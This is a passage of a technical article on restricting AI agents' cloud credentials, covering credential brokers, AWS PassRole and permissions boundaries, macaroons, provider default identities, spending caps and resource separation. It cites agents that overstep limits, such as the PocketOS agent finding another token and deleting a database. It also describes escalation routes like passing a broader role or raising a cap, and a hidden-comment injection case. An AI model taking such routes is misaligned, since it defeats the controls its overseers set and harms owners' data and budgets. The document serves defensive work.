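An hour-long token in PocketOS's file would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it, but expiry can't prevent a mistake that takes nine seconds with a token that is still valid. Cancelling a short-lived token can also take time. When an administrator revokes a session's refresh token, AWS stops issuing new access tokens at once, but the existing one keeps working for up to an hour. To cut off the agent immediately, the administrator has to add a policy that denies requests from that sign-in session. Access tokens from Railway's consent screen also expire within an hour of revocation, whereas deleting a long-lived API token takes effect immediately.

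### Keeping secrets away from the model

If a model can read a token, the token can end up in the conversation history, logs, error messages or code that the model writes. A credential broker prevents this by keeping the token outside the model's reach. The agent only names the service it needs. The broker then checks where the request is going, attaches the right token, sends the request and returns the response.

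Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, Corvic Security Vault, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for the company that makes it. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the isolated environment where the product runs agents' code, one with access to a GitHub account and the other with access to FRED, a service that supplies economic data. They made 16 checks and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. Some looked for secrets in places where programs commonly keep them, including environment variables and 12 well-known file locations. Others sent requests to three outside services that return whatever they receive, which would reveal whether the vault had attached a token to a request for the wrong destination. The code also had to complete a real request to GitHub, because an environment with no network connection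 would have passed the other checks without protecting anything.

All 16 checks gave the expected result. The code reached the GitHub account without holding the token, and the three outside services received no token. A request to FRED failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the message. This failure isn't among the 16 results because Kenney and colleagues scored working connections separately from security. They did not test cases where a permitted site redirects the request to another site, or where an attacker has taken over a permitted site. The vault worked as designed in this one small test by its makers, but the test can't show how often such a vault would fail against someone trying to break it.

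Kenney and colleagues also used their own judgement to rate eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale with a maximum of 25. The threat from secrets pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but that from connections with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. If PocketOS had kept its token in a vault, the agent wouldn't have found it in a file. But if PocketOS had connected the agent to Railway through the vault with that same token, the vault would have attached it to the deletion request like any other request.

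A broker can also check what each request does. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built one for agents that hand parts of their work to other agents. Each time an agent delegates a subtask, the broker issues a new token that covers only that subtask, expires quickly and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker then checks every tool call against the token, without using a model. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when the main agent passed on its own broad token.

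The contrast is dramatic largely because the scenarios gave each sub-agent a subtask of one or two actions, and the broker enforced those limits. The test therefore confirms that the program works, but it is little evidence of whether people would define real subtasks so tightly. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for a company that sells a related product. Their more useful result may be that each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which suggests that speed is no reason to skip one. They also found that the broker accepted a stolen token if the attacker could impersonate the agent that owned it.

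### Permitted actions can still be wrong

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, in which an agent is tricked into using its authority for someone else. The broker can do this only when the attack requires an action outside the agent's task. It would not stop the photo-site agent from following the hidden comment and creating a second web route, because the agent's task already requires permission to create routes.

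An agent can go beyond its task with a scoped credential even when no outsider is involved. The same `scheduler:CreateSchedule` permission lets it schedule the thumbnail job for every night or every minute. `s3:CreateBucket` lets it create the one bucket it needs and then another thousand with the same prefix, because AWS's permission rules evaluate each request without counting earlier ones. A staging-only token would have protected PocketOS's production database, but the agent could still have deleted a staging volume without being asked.

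## How can an agent be kept from creating something more powerful than itself?

The photo site's nightly job keeps running after the agent's credential expires because the job has its own role. The agent chooses that role when it creates the schedule in EventBridge Scheduler, the AWS service that runs scheduled jobs. It also chooses the role for the thumbnail function. Neither role inherits the limits on the agent's credential.

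Suppose a role in the same AWS account is used for nightly database backups and can read every customer record. The agent has no database permissions, but if it may attach any role to what it creates, it can schedule a job that runs under the backup role and copies the records into a bucket the agent can read. It might do this without stealing a credential or intending any harm, by trying another role after an access-denied error, much as the PocketOS agent looked for another token.

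On AWS, the `iam:PassRole` permission controls which roles a principal can attach to a resource. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* explains that this permission isn't an API call, but AWS checks it whenever someone creates a resource with a role or gives an existing resource a new one. The principal must have permission to pass that role, and both must belong to the same account. The role's trust policy, which lists who may assume the role, must also include the service that will use it. The backup role's list includes the scheduler because a schedule starts the backups, so the trust policy wouldn't stop the agent in this example.

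advancedweb.hu's *What is the iam:PassRole permission in AWS IAM* (2025) offers a rule of thumb: count the permissions of every role an identity can pass as that identity's own. The photo-site agent's credential doesn't let it read photos. But the agent writes the thumbnail function's code, and the function's role can read them, so for practical purposes the agent can too.

### The limit on everything the agent creates

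The authority of everything the agent creates must lie within the authority granted for the task. If T is the set of permissions granted for the task, E is the agent's own effective permissions, and P₁ to Pₙ are the permissions of the roles it can put to use, then:

E ∪ P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ ⊆ T

The list of roles has to include those that the agent can reach indirectly. The sample policy for a job's role in AWS's scheduler setup guide allows the job to run every function in the account. If the photo site's nightly job used that policy, the agent could schedule a colleague's function that deletes inactive customers, even though the agent has no permission to run that function itself. The job's role should therefore allow it to run only the thumbnail function.

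An older AWS post gives a stricter rule, that users should only be able to pass roles whose permissions they already have. Taken literally, this rule would require giving the agent direct access to the photos so that the function could have it. Comparing everything with T avoids that, because the administrator only has to decide that the task justifies access to the photos in the test bucket, whether the agent reads them itself or through a function.

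The agent's instructions could state the same rule, but the model might not follow it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the input. If a check refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can still use the other 1%. The provider's permission check gives the same answer no matter how persuasive the model's input was.

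### Roles made in advance

For the photo site, the safest arrangement is a short list of roles that the agent can use but not change:

1. The administrator creates a role called `thumb-function`, which can read and write photos in the test bucket and write logs. Its trust policy names only Lambda, the AWS service that runs functions.
2. The administrator creates a second role, `thumb-nightly`, which can run only the thumbnail function. Its trust policy names only the scheduler.
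3. The administrator lets the agent pass each role to its own service, and withholds every permission to create or edit roles.
4. The agent creates the function and the schedule, naming the appropriate role in each request. If it names any other role, AWS refuses the whole request and creates nothing.

The second role is necessary in any case. AWS's web console automatically creates a role for a new schedule, but anyone who creates a schedule through the API must supply an existing role. An agent without a ready-made role would need permission to create one.

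The policy statement for the function is short:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "iam:PassRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-tasks/thumb-function",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"iam:PassedToService": "lambda.amazonaws.com"}
  }
}
```

AWS's documentation explains each line:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Effect` | Grants a permission that AWS would otherwise refuse by default. |
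| `Action` | Covers attaching a role. AWS recommends a separate statement for this, so that the next line can list roles and nothing else. |
| `Resource` | Names the one role the agent may attach, by account number, path and name. An asterisk alone would cover every role in the account. |
| `Condition` | Allows the agent to give the role to Lambda but to no other service. |

A second statement does the same for `thumb-nightly` and `scheduler.amazonaws.com`. The trust policies already restrict each role to its own service, and AWS considers the condition necessary mainly for roles that several services can use. The condition still helps if someone later adds a service to the trust policy.

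An administrator can let an agent pass a group of roles by putting them under a shared path, such as `/agent-tasks/` in the example. A path resembles a folder name, and a policy can cover every role under it. AWS warns against using tags to control which roles the agent can pass, because this doesn't work reliably.

The short list has no effect if another policy grants more, because permissions from different policies on the same identity add up. According to AWS, its ready-made `AWSLambda_FullAccess` policy also lets the holder pass roles to Lambda. If an administrator attaches that policy to the agent, the agent can pass any role in the account that trusts Lambda.

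Editing existing functions needs a separate limit. AWS checks `iam:PassRole` only when a role is attached or replaced, so an agent that can edit a colleague's function can run its own code under whatever role that function already has. The agent should therefore be allowed to update only the functions made for its task.

The audit log can also mislead an investigator. CloudTrail contains no entries for `iam:PassRole` because it isn't an API call. To find out which role the agent attached to the thumbnail function, the administrator has to open the record of the `CreateFunction` request.

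### When the agent has to create roles

Some tasks, such as setting up a different application every day, need roles that nobody can prepare in advance. Human developers had this problem first. According to AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries*, central security teams became a bottleneck when they had to write every role. AWS introduced permissions boundaries so that developers could create roles up to a maximum set by the security team.

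An agent can work under the same arrangement. In the following policy, `task-max` is the boundary that the administrator has written for the task:

| Effect | Actions | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | `iam:CreateRole`, `iam:AttachRolePolicy`, `iam:PutRolePolicy` | Roles under `/agent-tasks/`, only if they have the boundary `task-max` |
| Allow | `iam:PassRole` | Roles under `/agent-tasks/`, only to Lambda or the scheduler |
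| Deny | `iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary`, `iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary` | Every role |
| Deny | `iam:CreatePolicyVersion`, `iam:DeletePolicyVersion`, `iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion`, `iam:DeletePolicy` | The policy `task-max` |

The first line lets the agent create a role and give it permissions, but the role can use only those that `task-max` also allows. AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* gives the example of a role with full administrator access whose boundary limits it to a handful of services. The condition has to cover attaching policies as well as creating roles. Otherwise, the agent could attach an administrator policy to an existing role that has no boundary. The agent's own role should be outside `/agent-tasks/` so that the agent can't add permissions to itself.

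The second line extends the earlier rule for passing roles to roles the agent creates. No unrelated role should go under that path, because the agent could attach it.

The third line stops the agent from removing a boundary or replacing it with a looser one. AWS's shorter sample denies only removal, which is enough if no other policy allows replacement. An administrator who has granted `iam:*`, which covers every identity operation, needs the broader denial. AWS's *Delegate permission management to developers by using IAM permissions boundaries* recommends that only full administrators be able to change boundaries.

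The last line prevents the agent from changing the boundary policy itself. AWS stores several versions of a policy, one of which is in force. An agent that could add a version or switch back to an older one could loosen the limit on every role at once without changing the roles themselves.

An agent can still create something more powerful than itself even when all four lines work as intended. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create users only if he gives them a certain boundary. AWS refuses Zhang's first request because he forgets the boundary. His second request includes it, and he creates a user who can read the company's Amazon S3 storage buckets, which Zhang himself can't do. AWS notes that María "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3".

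AWS compares the new identity with the boundary, not with its creator, so the photo site is safe only if `task-max` itself lies within T. AWS's own template would fail this test because it allows every storage operation on every bucket in the account. AWS labels that part of the template "OverlyPermissiveAllowedServices", but someone in a hurry may copy it unchanged.

The template does handle roles that create further roles. Its boundary allows a new role only if that role has the same boundary, so every later role is limited too. It's simpler for the photo site to leave all identity operations out of `task-max`, which stops the agent's roles from creating any roles.

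A permissions boundary limits what a role can do, but not who can use it. Whoever creates a role writes its trust policy, so an agent that creates one could let the wrong service, or even an outside account, use it. This is a good reason to prefer roles made in advance when the administrator can foresee what the task requires.

AWS's advice on where to put boundaries has changed somewhat with agents. Its older guidance favours putting them on the roles that developers create rather than on the developers, partly because a boundary can't exceed 6,144 characters and developers need many permissions. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, written for agents, recommends a boundary on every agent role and warns that agents without one may escalate their own privileges. The photo-site agent's dozen operations fit easily within that limit, so it can have its own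 boundary. It also needs the rule about new roles, because its boundary doesn't automatically apply to what it creates.

### Handing authority to another program

An agent can also share its authority directly, for instance when it asks a second agent to check the finished thumbnails. If it hands over its own token, the second agent can do everything the first one can. Macaroons, a kind of token Google researchers introduced in 2014, avoid this by letting any holder add restrictions that later holders can't remove.

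The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a signature from the key and the token's identifier. Anyone who wants to restrict the token uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

s₀ = H(K, identifier)

s₁ = H(s₀, "only the bucket photo-test-thumbs")

s₂ = H(s₁, "read only")

H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The first agent passes on the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but keeps s₁ secret. To remove "read only", the second agent would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The issuer knows K, so it can recompute the chain and reject any token whose signature doesn't match its restrictions. The first agent can narrow the token without contacting the issuer.

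The alternative is a child token, which the issuer creates at the agent's request. Nothing in such a token guarantees that it is narrower than its parent, so the issuer has to compare their permissions. If the issuer checks only whether the agent may create tokens, the agent can get one with an administrator's permissions. Unrestricted permission to use `iam:CreateRole` poses the same danger, because AWS doesn't compare the new role's permissions with the agent's. The required permissions boundary limits the new role instead. Child tokens require an extra request, but the issuer has a record of each one and can revoke them all together with the parent.

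The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built uses child tokens and does make the comparison. Only the program to which the broker issued a token can delegate that token further. In their tests, the broker refused requests to widen a token's scope, withstood ten other direct attacks on its design, and rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi chose the attacks themselves, so an outsider might find one they missed.

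Most developers have to add this protection themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three common frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none narrows authority by default when one agent delegates to another. The July 2026 version of MCP's authorisation rules ties a token to a particular server, but doesn't narrow the token's authority at each handover either.

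AWS's API doesn't accept macaroons, so the photo site could use them only with its own services or through a broker that translates them into AWS credentials. The nightly job uses its role, not the token of the agent that created it, so neither kind of token would restrict it.

### Identities that providers attach by default

Sometimes nobody chooses the identity. If a developer creates a function in the Lambda console without selecting a role, AWS supplies one that can only write logs. The thumbnail function couldn't read any photos with that role, but the developer would notice at once and no harm would follow. Some AWS services create and manage their own roles, called service-linked roles. AWS usually doesn't check `iam:PassRole` for these because the customer isn't passing a role. A short list of passable roles doesn't restrict them, so the administrator also has to limit which services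 the agent can use.

Other defaults have been much too broad. In March 2026, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed excessive permissions in Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google Cloud's service for hosting agents (The Hacker News, 2026). Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a test with an agent that the researchers had deployed themselves. The identity that Google attached to the agent by default could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download restricted software images belonging to Google. An outsider who took over an agent meant for one small job could therefore have read all the files in the project's buckets.

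The identity's access tokens also listed Gmail, Calendar and Drive among the services they could reach, and customers couldn't shorten the list. Google didn't grant the further permissions needed to open anyone's mail or files, so this was a latent weakness rather than an actual exposure. Unit 42 demonstrated the problem in a controlled environment and reported no real attacks. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks, but Google's response supports the main finding.

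Google revised its documentation to explain which identities Vertex AI uses and what they can access. It advised customers to replace the default identity with their own account, with only the permissions the agent needs. Google also changed how its development kit deploys agents, and confirmed that the default identity could not have altered the software images that other customers use. Two months earlier, when the security company XM Cyber reported related problems with Vertex AI's defaults, Google replied that the services were "working as intended". Customers who keep a default identity should therefore check its permissions themselves.

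Unit 42 found a similar problem at AWS. A starter toolkit for AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, creates the necessary roles with one command. According to Unit 42, those roles applied to the whole account, so any agent could read the stored conversations of every other agent, download their software and start agents with more authority than its own. AWS told Unit 42 that such roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation.

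Google now also offers a separate identity for each agent, which developers select when they create the agent. It gives the agent access to its own logs, sessions and memories, and to the models it runs on, but not to the project's buckets. Google Cloud doesn't let developers create long-lived keys for these identities or share them between agents by default. An administrator can confine an agent to the resources in one folder, whatever other permissions it has. This restricts the agent, but a server or function it creates may run under a different identity.

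Administrators should test these limits before relying on them. According to a comment in a sample policy in Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the policy stops all agents in an organisation from creating or deleting buckets. But it denies only the permissions to delete buckets and create roles, so an agent under that policy could still create buckets.

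## Can a spending limit stop an agent in time?

A permission check applies the same rule to an agent's thousandth server as to its first, so even a well-scoped credential doesn't limit the bill. The usual remedy is a budget, but people use that word for four controls that work differently, and some of them can't stop an agent that spends quickly.

| Control | What happens at the threshold | Example at the photo site |
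|---|---|---|
| Budget alert | The provider sends a message and keeps charging. | The developer gets an email when the test account passes $20. |
| Automatic action | The provider carries out a change that the customer chose beforehand. | After $20, AWS refuses to create anything new for the agent, but the existing function keeps running. |
| Spending cap | The provider refuses further charges or shuts services off. | AWS pauses everything in the test account at $20. |
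| Quantity limit | The provider refuses any request that would exceed a fixed number. | The agent can't run more than three servers. |

Alerts, automatic actions and most caps depend on spending records, which take time to compile. A quantity limit depends on what exists in the account, which the provider knows when the request arrives.

Customers sometimes rely on a spending alert as if it were a cap. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) describes a reader of The Register who ran up $30,141.33 in charges in April 2026 on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The reader had turned on Cost Anomaly Detection, which sends a notice when spending looks unusual.

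Alerts can also fail to warn a developer in time. AWS sends only one alert per budget period when actual spending passes a given threshold, so a developer who misses that email doesn't get another. Alerts based on forecasts need about five weeks of usage data, which a new account opened for an agent doesn't have.

### The delay in billing data

AWS (2026) updates its budget data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. It also charges for a resource some time after the resource is used, so spending can pass a threshold before AWS can send a notice. InfoQ reports a lag of up to 24 hours in AWS's cost reports.

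The loss between crossing the threshold and stopping the agent is roughly:

L ≈ r × (b + a)

Here r is the spending rate, b is the billing delay, and a is the time a person or program takes to react. The total bill is the threshold plus L.

The DN42 agent spent $6,531.30 in about 24 hours, an average of $272 an hour. At that rate, if billing data had lagged by 8 to 12 hours, the agent would have spent about $2,180 to $3,270 beyond a budget alert's threshold, even if the operator had responded to the alert instantly. If the alert had arrived at midnight and the operator had read it at eight in the morning, the agent would have spent another $2,180. With a 24-hour lag, the alert would have arrived after all the money had been spent.

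An average rate can understate the loss because the agent kept creating copies of its servers. If its spending rate had risen steadily from zero over the day, the last 8 hours would have cost about $3,630 and the last 12 about $4,900. But the delay is shorter when spending crosses the threshold just before an update.

A limit on quantity caps the spending rate r instead. If the agent may run at most three servers, each at an illustrative price of $0.05 an hour, the rent can't exceed 3 × $0.05 × 24 = $3.60 a day. The billing data may still arrive 12 hours late, but the agent can spend at most $1.80 in that time.

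However, the $3.60 is a daily figure, so three forgotten servers would cost $108 in rent over a 30-day month. Outgoing traffic and storage cost extra.

### Caps on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure

As of December 2026, all three large providers offer some kind of true cap, but none offers one to every customer for every service.

| Cap | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS spend limit | New customers on a paid plan, in a gradual release | All resources in one project, which is an AWS account with settings for sharing it |
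| AWS AI budget | Organisations, through their management account | Bedrock use charged by the token (a unit of text), across an account |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Customers who buy directly from Google | One of four services, in one project |
| Azure spending limit | Mainly subscriptions that include credit, such as those for students | The subscription's resources |

The AWS spend limit is the broadest, but most existing customers can't use it. Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* still said on 4 December 2026 that AWS didn't offer a hard limit. That is a fair description for everyone except new customers who have the new sign-up.

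The minimum spending limit is $20 a month, or more if AWS estimates that the project will probably spend more. When the project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources. The owner can also have AWS block new resources about seven days before the project would reach its limit, pause idle resources about five days before, and pause the most expensive ones about four days before. These earlier controls suit a bill that grows slowly. At the DN42 agent's average rate, the project would have reached a $500 limit in less than two hours, so only the final pause could have helped much.

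AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay for the project in a month before tax, but doesn't explain how it enforces this if usage data arrives late. AWS appears not to charge for the excess while the project is paused, because an owner who wants to reactivate the project must set a new limit that covers the month's spending plus "any usage that was not charged".

AWS has added faster controls for AI models. According to Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*, the AI budgets that AWS introduced on 1 December can block Bedrock within minutes after spending reaches the limit. Customers pay for what they use in those minutes, and budgets for individual users only send notices. AWS also announced Bedrock Gateway, which sits between users and models. AWS chief executive Matt Garman told Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, that the gateway gives each user, group or application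 a dollar budget "enforced before a request ever gets to the model".

Google's caps are less sweeping. Nambi (2026) announced them in July as a public preview in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. If the photo site ran on Google Cloud, its developer could cap the thumbnail function but not a rented server, which is what the DN42 agent bought.

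Google makes its caps faster by estimating costs from list prices instead of waiting for finished billing data. Nambi writes that caps on AI services trigger within minutes. Google still warns that the stop isn't instant, and it bills customers for any spending over the cap, as AWS does with its AI budgets. Requests already in progress finish, and storage or computing capacity that stays switched on keeps adding charges.

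Azure's limit is the oldest of these and the least useful to an ordinary business. When Lily (2023) asked about it in *How can I put a spending limit*, another user of Microsoft's support forum replied that pay-as-you-go subscriptions don't support one. A reply in Microsoft Q&A's *how do i put a limit on my monthly payment amount* says that subscriptions with commitment plans don't either, and recommends budgets with alerts instead. These answers are old, so anyone who depends on Azure should check its current terms. Where a limit is available and the customer reaches it, Azure shuts down virtual machines and releases the hardware behind them, and the customer loses settings such as virtual IP addresses, according to Microsoft's *Azure spending limit*.

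A cap doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it. AWS lets only project owners manage a spend limit, and Google requires a specific permission, but an agent using the owner's login has the owner's rights. On Google Cloud, the agent could also lift an enforced cap by hand, and the cap wouldn't trigger again that month unless someone increased the amount. Moving the project to another billing account would delete its caps. The agent's credential should therefore exclude all billing permissions.

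### Limits that act on the request itself

A provider can refuse an oversized purchase before it costs anything if the limit, like a quota, depends only on the request and on what already exists. On AWS, the main quotas for servers limit the number of virtual processors in each region. Each of the DN42 agent's servers had 48, so with a quota of 8, AWS would have refused the first one. Such a quota applies to everyone in the account, so it also restricts the agent's human colleagues. For the quota to hold, the agent must be unable to use other regions, which have their own quotas, or to call `servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease`, which requests an increase.

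An administrator can also ban expensive types of server. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whom InfoQ quotes, recommends doing this with an organisation policy. A policy statement that permits only two small types looks like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "ec2:InstanceType": ["t4g.nano", "t4g.micro"]
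    }
  }
}
```

Schmidt argues that an agent restricted to small servers "caps its own damage". That is true only if something also limits the number of servers, since a thousand small ones can cost more than five large ones. Both permitted types have two virtual processors, so a quota of eight virtual processors would allow four servers. The highest possible rent would then be four times that of the more expensive type, which the administrator can calculate before giving the agent a credential.

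#### Checking the price first

A program can instead estimate the price of each request and compare it with the money left. AWS does this for quantum computers. According to AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025), a customer sets a maximum for each machine, and AWS rejects any submitted task that would exceed the remaining budget. Under AWS's project spend limits, the purchase of a web domain similarly fails if its price doesn't fit within the limit.

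These prices are known in advance, but a server's cost depends on how long it runs, so the check needs an assumed lifetime, preferably one that the provider or another program enforces. The DN42 agent's five servers would have cost roughly $10 to $15 an hour together, or $1,680 to $2,520 for a week of hourly scans. A program with a $50 allowance would have refused them. The program would also have to set aside money as it approves each request, or two requests that arrive together could each be approved against the same $50.

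No such estimate can cover every cost. The cost of the photo site's web route depends on how many people ask for thumbnails, so it can't be calculated from the agent's request.

#### Alerts on creation

An alert on resource creation is far more useful than an alert on spending. AWS's audit log records a new server within minutes, but the server's cost may take a day to appear. InfoQ advises teams to set alerts on three operations before issuing an agent's first credential: `RunInstances`, which starts servers; `CreateStack`, which builds a set of resources from a template; and `InvokeModel`, which runs an AI model.

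If the DN42 operator had received such an alert after 15 minutes and taken another 15 to shut the servers down, the loss at the average rate would have been about $136. But an operator who slept for eight hours after the alert would have lost more than $2,000. A program that suspends the agent's credential and removes any unexpected server would react faster than a person.

#### Breaking loops

Limits on servers would not have prevented two of the best-known cases of runaway AI spending, because neither was a provisioning error. In one, thieves ran up a $14,000 bill by calling AI models with an agency's stolen keys. In the other, the accounting agent in Mandiant's report ran up a $50,000 bill by making 15,000 calls in under an hour, which also disrupted active business transactions, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

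The accounting agent spent so fast that even a cap with a five-minute delay would have let through more than $4,000. A loop breaker in the program around the model counts calls instead of dollars and stops the agent after, say, 20 failed attempts at the same step. At an average of about $3.33 a call, 20 attempts would have cost about $67.

A loop breaker in the agency's software wouldn't have stopped the thieves, because they used their own software. A limit had to apply to the keys, especially since AWS had removed a setting in 2025 that made customers turn on each model separately. Restricting the keys to the one model the agency needed, which was expected to cost under $100, would have reduced the damage, but thieves can make many calls to a cheap model too. To block those calls, the provider has to limit their rate or total cost.

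Patrick Hughes, a developer quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*, recommends a hard budget for each run of an agent and a kill switch "faster than the agent". He would also attach an idempotency key to every purchase, a unique label that lets the seller recognise a retry and return the original result instead of charging again. But if the model decides to build a second copy and the program gives that request a new key, the seller will treat it as a new purchase.

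### An agent with a payment token

In April 2026 Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe introduced a protocol that lets an agent open accounts and buy services for its user. It has three parts:

1. **Discovery.** The agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services and chooses what it needs.
2. **Authorisation.** Stripe, where the user has already signed in, confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one. Otherwise, it asks the user to grant access. The agent can then use the credentials that Cloudflare returns.
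3. **Payment.** Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token with which to bill the user. The agent never sees the card number.

A person still has to sign in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms and supply a payment method. By default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month at any one provider.

This default has an advantage over most of the large providers' controls because it is in place before the agent buys anything, even if the user has never thought about budgets. But Cloudflare suggests budget alerts for users who raise the limit, and those users would be relying on alerts for any spending between the old limit and the new one.

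The limit also doesn't stop unwanted purchases that fall within it. InfoQ relays an observation from Hacker News that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asks for superseal.club and the agent gets superseal.cc. Domains usually cost well under $100, so a spending limit wouldn't prevent this mistake, but naming the permitted domain would.

#### Many providers, many limits

The default limit of $100 a month applies to each provider separately, so the possible total grows with every provider the agent signs up with. Stripe's catalogue includes several dozen providers. An agent that used 30 of them could spend $3,000 a month without exceeding any default limit, and neither Cloudflare nor InfoQ mentions an overall limit. If one provider refused further spending, the agent might choose a similar service from the catalogue. It could do this without intending to evade the limit, since finding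 a service that works is part of its job.

In *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, Baker (2026) counts five spending controls that AI and cloud companies released between June and August 2026. Each covers only what its own vendor bills. For example, AWS can cap an agent's spending on Bedrock but has no record of what the same team spends on Google's models. Baker writes for Torii, which has an interest in tracking software costs across vendors, but the limitation follows from how the caps work.

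Someone therefore has to keep a total across providers. Stripe is well placed to do this for purchases through the protocol, because it issues the payment tokens. A company that also gives its agent an AWS key would need to subtract the agent's AWS spending from the same allowance, and AWS's figures arrive hours late. The simplest solution is to divide the allowance in advance. A company with a total allowance of $100 a month and four approved providers would set a $25 limit for each and block the agent from opening accounts anywhere else.

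Baker also distinguishes limits on a single run from limits on a billing period. A monthly limit lets an agent spend the whole amount in its first minute. A limit of $5 per run stops that, but a hundred runs can still cost $500. An agent that starts on a schedule needs both limits.

### The case against automatic shut-off

Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that providers should cut off service when a customer reaches their budget, unless the customer has opted out. Willison acknowledges that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget, but expects most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

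That is convincing for a test account, where an outage might set the photo site's developer back an afternoon, but less so for a live service that earns money. Help Net Security points out that the visitors an application is meant to serve also use up its budget, so a cap could shut the photo site down on its most successful day. An attacker could also easily take the site offline by sending enough requests to exhaust the budget. AWS recommends its spend limits for experiments and learning, and for production only where a brief pause is acceptable.

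Some of AWS's optional controls delete resources as well as pause them. When AWS identifies a server as one of a project's most expensive resources, it saves copies of the disks and terminates the server. If the expensive resource is reserved capacity for a customised AI model on Bedrock, AWS deletes the capacity and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the customer has to train the model again. If the owner takes no action for 90 days after a project is paused, AWS permanently deletes the data.

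Automatic shut-off can also fail because stopped resources start again. Many sites use auto-scaling, which starts a new server whenever one fails or traffic rises. If a budget action stops a server in an auto-scaling group, AWS's auto-scaling service restarts or replaces it. AWS advises customers to add a second action that removes permissions from the role that launches the servers. A database that AWS has stopped restarts after seven days, although a project spend limit will stop it again if spending is still at risk of exceeding the limit.

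#### When the billing data is wrong

Errors in billing data affect any control that reads it. In July 2026, AWS showed customers around the world estimated charges that were far too high. One customer who had spent $0.19 the previous month saw an estimate of nearly $2.5 billion, according to TNW's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*.

The Stack's *AWS admits bill error alarms failed to rouse engineering* (2026) reports AWS's explanation that a configuration change had broken the data the company uses to convert units when calculating charges. The false estimates appeared on the evening of 16 July, Pacific time, and remained for more than 34 hours, but actual bills were unaffected. AWS's alarms detected the problem after eight minutes but neither halted the calculation nor alerted an engineer, and the company learned of it from customers four and a half hours later.

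AWS confirmed that the error triggered false budget alerts. Automatic budget actions use the same estimates, so they could have denied permissions or stopped servers, but no published account identifies a customer who lost service this way. No-Code IRL's *AWS Just Showed Customers Fake Billion-Dollar Bills* claims that some customers had such actions in place, while tbreak writes only that automatic reactions "could, in theory" have paused services. A few shut-offs may have gone unreported, since companies don't always publicise outages. The incident didn't test AWS's new spend limits, which came out two months later.

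In a Hacker News discussion of the AWS error, one user with a $1 alert threshold reported deleting an entire setup by hand after receiving an estimate of $233 million. Another user noted that an automatic action to block uploads would have stopped their whole platform.

An estimate in the billions looks wrong, but The Stack reports that some customers saw sharp, believable increases that neither a person nor a program could easily have dismissed. A second cost-tracking tool might not have helped, because such tools often import AWS's figures. DoiT (2026), which sells one, warned its customers that they might receive false notices for this reason. A better check is to count the servers in the account and multiply by their listed prices. Actual charges can also be wrong. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, a pricing error in August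 2025 led Google to charge developers for AI output they had never generated.

No-Code IRL recommends that customers require a person's approval before any budget action takes effect. This protects a live site from false figures but adds to the reaction time in the loss formula. The photo site's developer can avoid much of this conflict by treating new and existing resources differently. If the figures look wrong, a program can immediately stop the agent from creating anything else. This interrupts a running service only if that service needs to add servers. The program can also shut everything down in the test account, but on the live site a person should check the server count first.

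## How can the agent's resources be kept apart from everyone else's?

Shutting down everything in a test account is safe only if nothing there belongs to anyone else. An administrator can separate an agent's resources from other people's with a dedicated account, a reserved name prefix, or ownership tags.

| Boundary | Who enforces it | What it costs | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account (a project on Google Cloud) | The provider, on every request | The work of running another account | Shared domains, networks and bills |
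| Name prefix | The provider, where policies can refer to names | A naming rule that colleagues must respect | Resources that the provider identifies by a random code |
| Ownership tags | The provider, where services support tag conditions | Policies that differ from service to service | Anyone who can edit the tags |

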